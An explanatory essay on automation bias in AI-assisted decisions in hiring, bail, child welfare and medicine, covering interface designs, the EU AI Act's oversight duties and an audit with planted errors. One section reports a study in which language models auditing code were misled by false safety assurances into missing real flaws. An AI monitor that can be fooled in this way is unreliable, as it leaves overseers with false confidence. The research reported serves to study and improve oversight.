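An employer that keeps records of its decisions can count how often each group is chosen, but moderate bias is still easy to miss. If an AI favours one group in 75% of decisions and the recruiter always follows it, that group will get at least 12 of 16 places only 63% of the time, so an employer who waited for such a result before investigating would miss the bias in more than a third of cases. A hospital that hires a few nurses a year may never make enough decisions to detect the bias, while a software vendor with hundreds of customers could have enough data within days.

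The right comparison also depends on who applied. If 70% of the qualified applicants are White, a fair chooser will give White applicants at least 12 of 16 places 45% of the time. People may also disagree about who is qualified or what a fair distribution is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the "unbiased true outcome" is unstable for many of human reviewers' tasks, which makes it hard to show that automation bias influenced them.

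### How a biased ranking gets past a reviewer

Reviewers can make a commission error by not looking, by looking without seeing, or by discounting what they see, and all three can happen with the pattern across cases as well as with a single CV. A reviewer may not keep count of whom she selects, may look at one shortlist after another without noticing that they favour the same group, or may notice this and assume there is a good reason for it.

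Wilson and colleagues did not record what participants read. They excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant chose the unqualified applicant, but many people who had not read the CVs could have remained in the results. A participant who accepted both recommendations without reading anything, then picked the third person at random, would choose the unqualified applicant only one time in three. The researchers also excluded 429 other rounds because the AI had made its neutral or moderate recommendations in the wrong proportions.

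Reviewers also have little reason to look for a pattern of bias, because checking takes their time, and the rejected applicant bears the loss if they miss it. If the applicants are equally qualified, the employer still gets an equally good hire, although it may face a discrimination claim.

### Recruiters and bankers with reasons of their own

People might defer less when they have a reason to prefer one applicant over another. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose between the two in each pair. A table showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier added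 up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done on the task.

Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

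The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The mixing formula puts their rate of deferring at about 0.1, compared with 0.8 for severe bias in the American experiment. Still, the professionals favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory AI.

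A reviewer can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on some of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms, because most would have earned more by always following the AI. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A reviewer who thinks this way may notice that a ranking is biased and accept it anyway, if she thinks it will help her find profitable customers or productive staff.

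The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap between 0.1 and 0.8. The European professionals had money at stake, received an explicit warning and could see differences between applicants. The American participants had no money at stake and no warning, and the applicants' equal CVs gave them little reason to disagree with the AI. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, whose experiment used German and Turkish applicants, found that people relied less on recommendations when they noticed the bias, which supports the idea that the warning explains part of the gap. An experiment that varied only how much the applicants differed could show how often people defer to the AI just because the applicants are tied.

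### A gender gap on a Danish job site

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Their data show how recruiters behave over months of ordinary work, which experiments with invented jobs can't. For each job, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could examine the recommendations or skip them, then search the database herself and contact suitable people. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

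Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable under a common American rule of thumb. The severely biased condition in the American experiment would have a ratio of about 0.58, because disfavoured applicants had a 55% chance and favoured ones 95%.

| People selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
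|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through the recruiter's own searches after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted when the recruiter examined the list | 0.85 |
| All contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |

The recruiters chose a more even mix of men and women from the AI's list than its top recommendations contained, and their own later searches produced a still more even mix. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced fairer results than either alone.

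The evidence that recruiters partly corrected the AI is stronger than the evidence that the AI improved on recruiters working alone. Recruiters chose when to examine the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs with and without AI may have differed in ways that affected the ratio. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 is also small.

The ratio compares people with everyone in the database, not with others equally qualified for the same job. If a site has many vacancies in fields where few women work, its ratio can fall below 1 without bias in the selection. The search results hid gender, so it is unclear how recruiters made the list more balanced. They may have judged experience differently from the AI, which had perhaps learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

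### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

A reviewer could also accept a low score for a member of one group but question the same score for someone else. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) call this selective adherence in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. It can lead to discrimination even if the ranking treats the groups alike.

Participants in three Dutch experiments imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate and came either from an algorithm or from human experts. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the scores and evaluations always disagreed about who was weakest.

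Most participants followed the written evaluation. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% did so when it came from experts. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, the figures were 4.8% for the algorithm and 8.6% for the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias, which they had defined as following an algorithm more than equivalent human advice.

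That comparison would miss people who defer equally to both, but few participants seem to have deferred at all. In the first two experiments, 9.0% of those with algorithmic advice dismissed the third teacher, whom neither source had ranked last. They dismissed the teacher with the lowest score hardly any more often. As in Skitka's written scenarios, participants had both pieces of evidence in front of them, so the results provide little evidence about people who would have to go and look for it. It is also unclear which participants were wrong, because if the score really was 95% accurate, those who overrode it may have dismissed the better teacher.

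To test for selective adherence, the researchers sometimes gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed her.

| Experiment and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
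| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among the public, 12.3% followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan surname and 8.6% did so against one with a Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is weak because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Most of the difference also came from people who received human advice. Among those advised by the algorithm, the gap was one percentage point, so the experiment provides little support for selective adherence to algorithms specifically.

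The civil servants were instead less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm with nationality among its criteria to select benefit claims for scrutiny, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of an algorithm in government. They may have become more alert to discrimination, or more careful about how their answers looked.

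Tax officials had checked the selected claims by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and their investigations were discriminatory. An official who sees only selected files cannot easily notice that similar families with one nationality were not selected. If he also treats a second nationality as suspicious, his check adds to the bias.

### Risk scores for defendants

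*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found stronger evidence of selective use in an experiment on bail. American courts often use risk scores when judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In the experiment, 554 members of the public estimated the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Each person assessed 25 real defendants and earned more for accurate predictions. One group saw only a description of each defendant, including race, while the other also saw a score from an algorithm that did not use race.

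The score's effect in raising participants' risk estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for White ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to set their estimate above the score when the defendant was Black. These are relative differences, and judges might behave differently from the public. But the results show that removing race from an algorithm does not stop people from using its output unequally, because they can still see the defendant's race.

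People who saw the score also made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. The algorithm itself was only modestly accurate. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier only about 67% of the time. Participants' opinions of its accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it was, and those most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. A court could therefore learn little about a score's effect by asking judges whether they trust it.

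### Child-welfare workers who noticed wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information for catching mistakes. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

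The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had mistakenly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. The workers could still see the correct records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families also offered services more often when the score had been too low, which suggests that the screening workers had recognised real problems.

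This is good evidence that professionals don't always follow a score, but it is better evidence about omission errors than about commission errors. Except at the highest scores, workers did not clearly correct scores that were too high. The 57% is also not a rate of commission errors. Some families with a mistaken flag may have needed an investigation for reasons outside the tool's records, and nobody knows how many of those cases the workers would have investigated without the flag.

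De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having spoken to the caller, being able to consult the original records and having learned the job without the tool helped workers catch errors. A new employee who has always worked with a score might not do as well. The fault also made each wrong score contradict something in that family's file. A biased ranking of equally qualified applicants need not contradict anything in their files, so the Allegheny workers' success does not imply that reviewers would notice discrimination.

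A randomised trial with 4,681 observations shows that a score can help even if people don't follow it closely. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-protection workers access to a similar tool for a random selection of families. When the tool was available, the teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

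The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from searching a family's history and let them focus on what had changed. Access to the score also reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm to them. This finding is less certain because Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not test this directly because the algorithm could not legally make such decisions by itself.

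### What an override rate can show

Organisations can easily count how often their staff override a system, but the rate alone doesn't show whether staff override the right cases. A low rate may look like evidence that nobody is checking, even if the few overrides are correct. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 5 of them wrong, and three reviewers each override 5.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
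|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Overrides only correct advice | 0 | 5 | 10 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 5%. A fourth reviewer who never overrides anything would leave 5 errors, which is fewer than two of those three would leave. The Allegheny figures are more informative than an override rate alone because they distinguish between correct and mistaken flags. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the mistaken ones.

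A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every decision about release before trial. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only to 35% before falling back. Judges must therefore have overridden at least 61% of the recommendations for release (55 ÷ 90). The study that Green and Chen cite found no effect on racial disparities. But another study of Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black, so the overrides increased the disparity.

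An override rate, like a following rate, has to be compared with what people would have decided without the system. Participants in the American hiring experiment went against the severely biased AI on about 10% of shortlists for high-status jobs. This indicates deference because, without recommendations, their choices would have differed from the AI's about half the time. The same 10% could be a sign of careful review if the tool were accurate and the differences between applicants were clear.

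## 2021 to 2026: Designs and legal duties meant to make people check

Reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's experiments, and training and accountability helped only partly. Since 2021, researchers have also tried redesigning the decision process so that people must think before accepting an output or can check it more easily.

### Making people wait or decide first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended both. In a quarter of the scored questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph and recommended replacing something else.

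- In the decide-first design, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- In the waiting design, a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- In the on-demand design, the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.

In two other designs, the advice and an explanation appeared at once. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who each used two designs. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

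| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs restored 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that participants lost when the advice was wrong. Yet accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which suggests that participants also rejected more of the correct advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with a forcing design.

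On these figures, a forcing design raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the design would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. This estimate is rough, because a small error in the averages would change it a lot, but a hospital should not assume that more disagreement with accurate software means better decisions.

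In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes this argument more generally. When an AI is more accurate than the person using it, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The article suggests that people override good advice partly because they want to contribute and partly because they underestimate the system. It proposes sending a case to a person only when the AI is unsure or the person is known to be good at that kind of case. A forced pause limited to those cases would slow people down less than one applied to every case.

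The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment does not show whether making people decide first helps more than making them wait, which gives them time to form a judgement but does not require one. It also did not record where participants looked, so those who followed wrong advice could have ignored the photograph or discounted what they saw in it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort, while users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand it.

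The experiment is only weak evidence that forced pauses mainly help people who already like to think hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and so widen the gap between them and others. Among participants high in this trait, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But the two reductions are not very different, and with forcing both groups found the right ingredient significantly more often when the AI was wrong.

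A gentler way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

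### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations of an algorithm's output have a mixed record. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations shortened the time people took but did not reduce automation bias, and sometimes increased it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations listing the features behind a prediction made people rely more on wrong output, while explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions.

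In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that the results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. On this account, an explanation should help only if it lowers *c* in the checking rule, the effort of checking, enough to make checking substantially easier than doing the task without it.

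They tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

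The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, but had no detectable effect in the two smaller sizes. A small maze is easy to solve alone, so the route saves little work. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following the words across the maze was hard work too.

In a further version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, and zero out of 45 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 7%. The result still suggests that commission errors rarely come from people discounting a contradiction that is unmistakable and takes no effort to see. The design is of limited use, because software that can detect when its route crosses a wall can also detect that its answer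 is wrong, and there is no need to show that answer to anyone.

Butz and colleagues at LMU Munich found nearly the opposite in a study of 200 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy, but the effect vanished as decisions became harder. The difference may be due to the kind of explanation. A person can trace a route through a large maze without being able to solve the maze, but a list of the features that influenced a prediction helps only someone who already has a good idea of what those features should imply.

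A recruiter would therefore gain more from an explanation such as "eight years in intensive care" with a link to that line of the CV, which she can check in seconds, than from "experience contributed 40% of the score".

### Warning recruiters about errors

Kupfer and colleagues tested warnings in the selection of job applicants. Their 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard contained three planted errors per job: it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles, not from the overview.

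One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

In the first task, the group warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8.3 for the group given basic instructions. In the second task, the warned group spent longer on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not contain the planted errors. Only four of 18 comparisons of checking behaviour showed significant differences, including these two. People given a general warning can evidently check more without knowing where to look.

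The warning did not improve their choices. Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group picked 4.39 on average in both tasks, and the group with basic instructions picked 4.10 and 4.46. There was little room for improvement, since even unwarned participants caught many of the errors. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, someone who copied it would have picked at most three suitable applicants. But the warned group rated their own decisions as significantly better, so an employer that asked its recruiters whether the warning had helped would have been misled.

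The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. This is hard to reconcile with the accountability experiment of 2000, because these participants did expect to explain themselves. The researchers suggest that everyone in a university computer room may already expect some kind of evaluation. It may also be that a sentence about responsibility in written instructions is too weak to have an effect.

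People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. But careful people may both read more and judge better, so this does not prove that making people read more would improve their decisions.

### Fluent answers from chatbots

Unlike a ranking, a chatbot's answer usually comes with reasons. Readers can mistake these reasons for a check that somebody has already made, but they come from the same model as the answer and may share its mistake. The prose is also equally smooth whether the answer is right or wrong, so readers don't get the warning that a human adviser's hesitation would give them. They have to check the claim against an independent source.

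In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Wording can counteract this to some extent. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. The benefit depends on which answers are hedged, because hedges on every chatbot answer would be as uninformative as the word "Verify" on every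 instruction in Skitka's experiment.

Sources can also help readers discover mistakes, though they can make a mistake look well supported. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. But the physicians who used CORA often gave up a correct answer when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer.

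AI developers have written some of these concerns into the published guidelines for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user, and ranks a confident wrong answer below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated in their confidence and to support people's independent thinking. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write.

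These are aims for how models should behave, and meeting them would not guarantee that users check the output. A model that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong gives users a good reason to stop checking its confident answers, including the few that are mistaken. Developers could gauge this problem by measuring how often users catch confident errors, as well as how often the model makes them.

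### Reflection machines

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a proposal for a "reflection machine", software that asks the user questions instead of giving another answer. It prompts a doctor to consider why the system made its recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible and what the system may have overlooked. It might flag an unusual patient profile or two pieces of data that conflict. The aim is to make it harder to defer to the system, so that the doctor has her own reasons for her decision.

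They consider several objections. Reflection takes time, so the proposal does not suit decisions that people have to make in seconds. Doctors may learn to click through the questions as a formality. The questions might also be biased or miss the relevant problem, and the hospital would then have added a second system for people to over-rely on.

Their reply to the last objection is that a reflection machine gives the user questions rather than facts, so there is less to defer to. This is only partly convincing. Pointing out that two pieces of data conflict is a factual claim. A doctor who gets used to such prompts may also take their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would be an omission error caused by the safeguard.

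They also describe "defeaters", signals that give a specific reason to doubt an output. One kind warns that the output may be unreliable, for example because the input data are poor. The other presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory values that fit condition B better when the system has diagnosed condition A. This resembles the highlighted route through the maze, because it makes the contradiction easy to see. Too many such signals would overload people or lead them to ignore all of them, and Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to future research. They present both ideas as proposals and do not report an experiment showing that either reduces commission errors.

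### Language models that rely on a tool's assurances

*Trusting the Tool*, a study from October 2026, suggests that an AI system used to check another can make the same kind of error as people. The researchers asked language models whether pieces of computer code contained security flaws, and gave them notes like those that code analysis software produces. Some notes were false, reporting either a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or the absence of a check that was there (a false alarm). In both cases, the model could find the truth by reading the code.

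The study covered 11 model configurations from four Chinese developers and 16,572 audits. False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. In its answers, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. The researchers suggest that models look for the missing check after an alarm but stop looking after an assurance.

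When asked to check each claim separately, the same model refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. In the terms used for people, this suggests a failure to look at the evidence more than a tendency to discount it or an inability to understand it. However, the model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a piece of code when those claims were assurances.

The researchers then tried eight ways of presenting the notes. In the decide-first version, the model audited the code without notes and then reconsidered with them. This made true notes more useful but did little against false assurances, raising accuracy by about 5 points. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note did not help either.

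Moving the check into a separate step worked better. The first request was to test each claim against the code, and the second showed the auditing model which claims had failed. The DeepSeek model's accuracy when given false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs of code samples. For an Alibaba model, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first sample, with strong statistical support, but by only 7 points in a second, where the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the best of four versions using the same data they then used to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The same problem can arise in research on people, so an employer that tries several designs on its recruiters and keeps the best one should test it again on new cases.

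The results give employers a reason to test an AI reviewer with false reassurances as well as false warnings, since it may check "this applicant meets all requirements" less carefully than "this applicant has no valid licence". They do not show how people, or models from other developers, would behave.

### Whether online participants are a fair test

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from studies that paid people to look at meals or mazes. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this may exaggerate automation bias. Online workers want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer, so they have little reason to check.

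Of the 41 papers they reviewed, only 12 tested the experts for whom the system was meant. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none involved experts doing tasks from their own work. Of the studies that did find it, five used online workers and two gave experts tasks unrelated to their jobs. The three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. (These groups add up to ten, so the survey apparently counts one study inconsistently.)

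An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues provides some support for this objection. Participants were offered either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. A patient's health or a professional reputation might make a larger difference than 50 cents did.

Expertise and a realistic task do not always prevent errors, since very experienced radiologists and the physicians who used CORA still made them. Some professionals also lack strong incentives to check. A recruiter who is short of time and never learns what happened to the applicants she rejected may have incentives closer to an online worker's than to a surgeon's.

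The experiments with online participants are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting error rates at work. If a highlighted route helps where a written one does not, the reason probably applies to professionals too. But the finding that 64% of online participants followed wrong advice about meals does not mean that 64% of recruiters would follow a wrong ranking. Even the comparison between designs could change at work, because a forced pause helps people less if they would have checked anyway.

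### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns awareness of automation bias into a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

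- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because pairs who watched the same display did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment.

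The Act's original text applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and similar uses. The current text of the Act gives the date that binds employers.

Making people aware of automation bias does not necessarily prevent commission errors. Skitka's students still made many such errors after training about the bias, and the participants who were warned in Kupfer's study chose no better than the others. Article 14 sets no limit on how often reviewers may follow wrong output. A provider could include a warning and an override button, and an employer could train its staff, without either knowing whether anyone catches mistakes.

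Ben Green, who also worked on the bail experiment with risk scores, makes a stronger criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He says the promise of human oversight still makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and, when harm follows, lets the vendor and the agency blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

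Some evidence suggests that human reviewers do better than Green's argument implies. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught some of the wrong scores, and Danish recruiters chose a more balanced group than the AI had recommended. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so it does not rely on oversight alone. But Green is still right to demand that, if a system is considered safe partly because people review its output, somebody should have tested whether those people catch its errors.

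Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that passing validation gives a medical AI system authority, so pathologists under time pressure may question it less. As the AI takes over routine work, they may also lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy and audits that look for patterns of error. Gitau adds that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a clinician accepts a recommendation without enough scrutiny.

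Legislators cannot wait for perfect evidence either. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for AI policy in general, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed to harm. Requiring employers to measure the results of an oversight duty would let legislators act early with less risk of entrenching a measure that does not work.

### An audit with inserted errors

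An employer can insert mistakes on purpose to measure whether its reviewers catch them. Kupfer and colleagues recommend something similar as training, with feedback whenever a reviewer misses a planted error. Airport security services already do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the hospital group that uses the nurse-ranking software employs 20 recruiters. For a test, the group selects pairs of past applications in which one applicant clearly met the advertised requirements and the other did not. Two experienced nurses confirm this without seeing the software's ranking. Because these vacancies are closed, no applicant can lose a job through the test.

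The hospital prepares ten test pairs. Half the recruiters see five with a wrong ranking and five with no ranking, and for the other half the two sets are swapped. Every pair appears both ways, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. Mixed in with the test pairs, each recruiter also sees 45 pairs with a correct ranking. The recruiters know that the hospital runs such audits but not which cases belong to one.

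| Ranking shown | Decisions | Wrong applicant chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Wrong | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Correct | 900 | 36 (4%) |

The recruiters followed 40% of the wrong rankings, but they would have chosen the wrong applicant in about 12% of those cases anyway, so the ranking caused about 28 additional errors per 100 decisions. If a wrong ranking never leads anyone to the right answer, it caused errors in 32% of the decisions that would otherwise have been correct (28 of 88). With 100 decisions in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 40 percentage points. The true interval is somewhat wider because decisions by the same recruiter tend to be similar.

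The hospital can also work out whether the review reduces errors. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of real cases. In 100 decisions, the recruiters would make 3.8 errors by overruling correct rankings (4% of 95) and 2 by following wrong ones (40% of 5). That total of 5.8 is lower than the about 12 errors they would make without the software, but higher than the 5 they would make by always following it. For their review to reduce errors, they would have to overrule fewer correct rankings or catch more of the wrong ones.

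The hospital needs to know how the 40 errors happened before it can choose a remedy. It can log whether recruiters opened both CVs and, right after some decisions, ask them how much intensive care experience each applicant had. If most had not opened the CVs, the software could show the relevant lines beside the ranking. If they had opened the CVs but could not recall the applicants' experience, requiring more clicks would not help, and the hospital might reduce the number of cases per hour or have recruiters write down each applicant's experience before they see the ranking. If they knew the facts and followed the ranking anyway, the hospital should ask them why, since they may believe that the software uses information they don't have or that managers dislike overrides.

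The number of inserted errors affects the result. Here 10% of the rankings are wrong, twice the real rate, and recruiters who notice this will probably check more carefully than usual. The audit would then make everyday checking look better than it is. A lower error rate is more realistic but requires more cases. At 1%, the hospital would need 10,000 ranked decisions to observe 100 with wrong rankings. It could spread these over a year of ordinary work, provided it can keep test decisions from affecting real applicants.

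To test whether recruiters defer to a biased ranking, the hospital needs a different set of cases, because no single ranking of two equally qualified people is wrong. It could give each recruiter 16 such pairs in which the software always ranks the applicant from the same group first. It would switch the favoured group for half the recruiters, so that their own preferences cancel out. If they ignored the rankings, the recruiters should on average choose the applicant ranked first half the time. If they choose that applicant in 260 of the 320 decisions, or 81%, the formula used for the American hiring experiment implies that they deferred in about 63% of cases. The hospital can then ask each recruiter whether she noticed a pattern in the rankings, and ask those who did why they went along with it.
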